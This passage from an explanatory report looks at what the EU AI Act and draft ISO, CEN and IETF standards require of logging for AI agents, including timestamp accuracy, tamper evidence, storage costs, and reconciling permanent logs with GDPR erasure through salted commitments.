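- A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

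The last exception could matter a great deal for agents. Companies often replace an agent's language model, and the exemption may depend on whether regulators consider that a significant change of design.

### The two draft standards

Standards are voluntary, but following one can make compliance easier to show. If a company follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical groundwork and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart, designed to fit the Act.

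ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, and the German standards body DIN now refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence*. The European edition is still a final draft.

The 2025 draft of this standard appears in *Artificial intelligence*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The draft recommends that log entries have timestamps and requires the timestamps to be as accurate as is appropriate for the event and the system's purpose. It also recommends that entries follow the order of events where technically feasible, and requires the company to explain and justify the accuracy of its timestamps. A company whose clock is 15 ms slow could therefore comply if it documented the error and gave a good reason for accepting it, although that error is enough to reverse the order of the payment and the warning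 in the log.

The draft takes a similar approach to tampering, requiring each organisation to identify its own needs for integrity and confidentiality. It requires links between events only where they are feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary for managing risk. The draft would help investigators more directly by requiring documentation of how the system handles logging failures, for example when the log's memory fills up.

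The European draft has been out for comment since 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply. The draft links some requirements to the kind of harm a system could cause. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the company must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source, which may take much longer than six months.

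The draft defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so R's failure to verify the account could be something to log. It defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, so a supplier could truthfully say that its hash chain protects integrity in the cryptographers' narrower sense and still not meet the draft's definition.

### The IETF draft on agent identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another draft, does require tamper evidence. It combines existing standards into a model for identifying agents and controlling what they may do. According to the IETF's page for the draft, a working group adopted it and replaced it with a new version, known as AIMS. Adoption gives AIMS more standing than an individual draft such as Sharif's, but AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

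According to Zhao, the audit section of AIMS says that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The section's stated aim is to let people reconstruct what an agent did and what it had permission to do. It requires at least seven fields, including the action the agent requested, but not the arguments that determine the action's effect.

In the payment case, a log that met the minimum could record that X asked to make a payment but omit the destination account, 30517724. Somebody could then change the account number in the actual call, and every required field would still be correct. OWASP, a software-security organisation, does advise companies to log arguments such as the account number.

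AIMS is stricter about approvals. A click on "confirm" in an agent's chat window counts as authorisation only if it corresponds to a permission from a separate authorisation server. But each company decides which actions need such a permission, so a company could follow the draft and still let X pay without asking anyone.

### Claims of compliance

Some companies describe the law as stricter or more specific than it is. OriginStamp, a timestamping company, argues that the word "traceability" in the Act implies protection against tampering. That reading is possible, but it isn't stated in Article 12. OriginStamp also describes prEN 18229-1 as a standard on security requirements, when its subject is logging. Containment AI (2026) advised companies in April to check before August that their logs were unsampled and provably unaltered. The advice is sensible, but Article 12 contains neither requirement,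 and the August date has since changed.

The same kind of mistake appears in technical documents. Sharif, whose draft lists his employer as CyberSecAI, claims that his format maps directly to Article 12. Article 12(2) lists the three purposes, but he writes that it requires logging to conform to recognised standards. He also gives August 2026 as the starting date, although the draft's latest version came out after the postponement. BAUER GROUP's unfinished guide presents the list for biometric systems as a minimum for all high-risk systems.

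A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which provision or clause each feature is meant to satisfy. Neither logging standard yet gives a product a presumption of compliance with the Act.

### What secure logging costs

The ISO draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, but gives no figures. The Flight Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues provides a rough estimate of the overhead. For each event, it typically added 28 microseconds, and it added 240 bytes to the 272 that plain logging used.

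Suppose the company makes 1,000 payments a day and keeps the logs for six months. Each payment has eight events and involves three model calls, with 100 kilobytes of text per call.

| What the company stores | Size after six months |
|---|---|
| Plain event records | 0.4 GB |
| Extra data for tamper evidence | 0.35 GB |
| Text of the model calls | 55 GB |

Tamper evidence nearly doubles the size of the event records but adds less than 1% to total storage. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing everything would cost little more than a dollar a month by the end. The text takes up more space, and some formats can't fit it in their records. Sharif recommends at most 64 kilobytes per record and has verifiers reject any record above 256 kilobytes, so long prompts would need to be stored separately.

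The extra delay would typically be about 0.2 ms per payment. Closing a batch could take the recorder 30 ms or more, which is longer than the whole payment case but hard to notice beside a model call that takes seconds. If the recorder handled one event at a time and paused for 30 ms after every 100 events, it could record roughly 3,000 events a second, or more than 300 payments.

Operating-system monitors are more demanding because they may record every file and process used on a busy machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, which collects these records with eBPF and protects them cryptographically. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier tamper-evident systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better on realistic workloads. It also lost almost no records, which may be the most useful result for an investigator because overload is one way records go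 missing.

Computing power and storage are small expenses for most agents. Checking the logs, controlling who can read them and handling personal data will probably cost more, but the drafts and measurements above include no estimates of those costs.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

If the supplier is a person trading under their own name, account number 30517724 is personal data. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to erase such data in many circumstances, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. Exceptions include data that the company needs to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim. If no exception applies, the company may have to delete the account number from a log designed to keep it forever.

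Deleting the text from a hash-chained entry changes the entry's hash and breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a "tombstone", which must keep the old record's hash because the next entry contains it. A reader can no longer recompute that hash from the original content, and has to trust that the deletion was legitimate.

A cleaner method keeps the personal data out of the chain from the start by using a salted commitment:

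1. The harness generates a secret random number *r*, called a salt, for the account number *m*. A 256-bit salt is long enough that nobody can guess it.
2. It computes *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of the salt and the account number joined together, and writes only *c* in the log.
3. It stores *r* and *m* in a separate database that allows deletion.
4. To prove what the entry said, the company reveals *r* and *m*, and a reader checks that they produce *c*.
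5. To erase the account number, the company deletes every copy of *r* and *m*. The chain still verifies because *c* hasn't changed.

The salt must be kept secret and deleted too, because anyone who has it can find the account number by trial and error, as with a plain hash. Sharif's format is weaker here because it specifies plain SHA-256 hashes for inputs and content. A short, predictable payment instruction would not be hard to recover from its hash, although a long conversation would be.

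Alternatively, the company can encrypt the content and later delete the key. This works well when copies exist in backups or on storage that can't be overwritten, because they all become unreadable at once. But the encrypted text remains, so anyone who kept the key or later breaks the encryption could read it. With either method, nobody can prove that the company didn't keep a secret copy.

The loss of evidence is considerable:

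| Question | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Did X's log contain an entry at this position? | Yes | Yes |
| Has anyone changed the commitment since an outsider's checkpoint? | Can be checked | Can be checked |
| Which account did X's entry name? | Can be checked | Unknown |
| Did P's instruction name the same account? | Can be checked | Unknown |
| Does the number in G's record match X's entry? | Can be checked | Unknown |

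The last two rows follow from the salts. P's and X's commitments to the same account number differ because each has its own salt. Once the salts are gone, nobody can tell whether the numbers matched. Even if G still has the number 30517724, an investigator can't test it against X's entry. A plain hash would have allowed that test, but it would also have let others recover the number.

If each field has a separate salt, the company can erase the account number and still prove the amount. But it could also hide a mistaken payment by deleting the salt and calling this routine erasure. A signed record of each deletion, with its date and reason, would at least show that the deletion happened, and an outside party could keep copies of the salts until the retention period ends.

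Before deletion, the company could also ask an auditor to compare the account numbers in P's and X's entries and sign the result. The signed statement would show later whether those numbers matched, but not whether R had sent P the same number.
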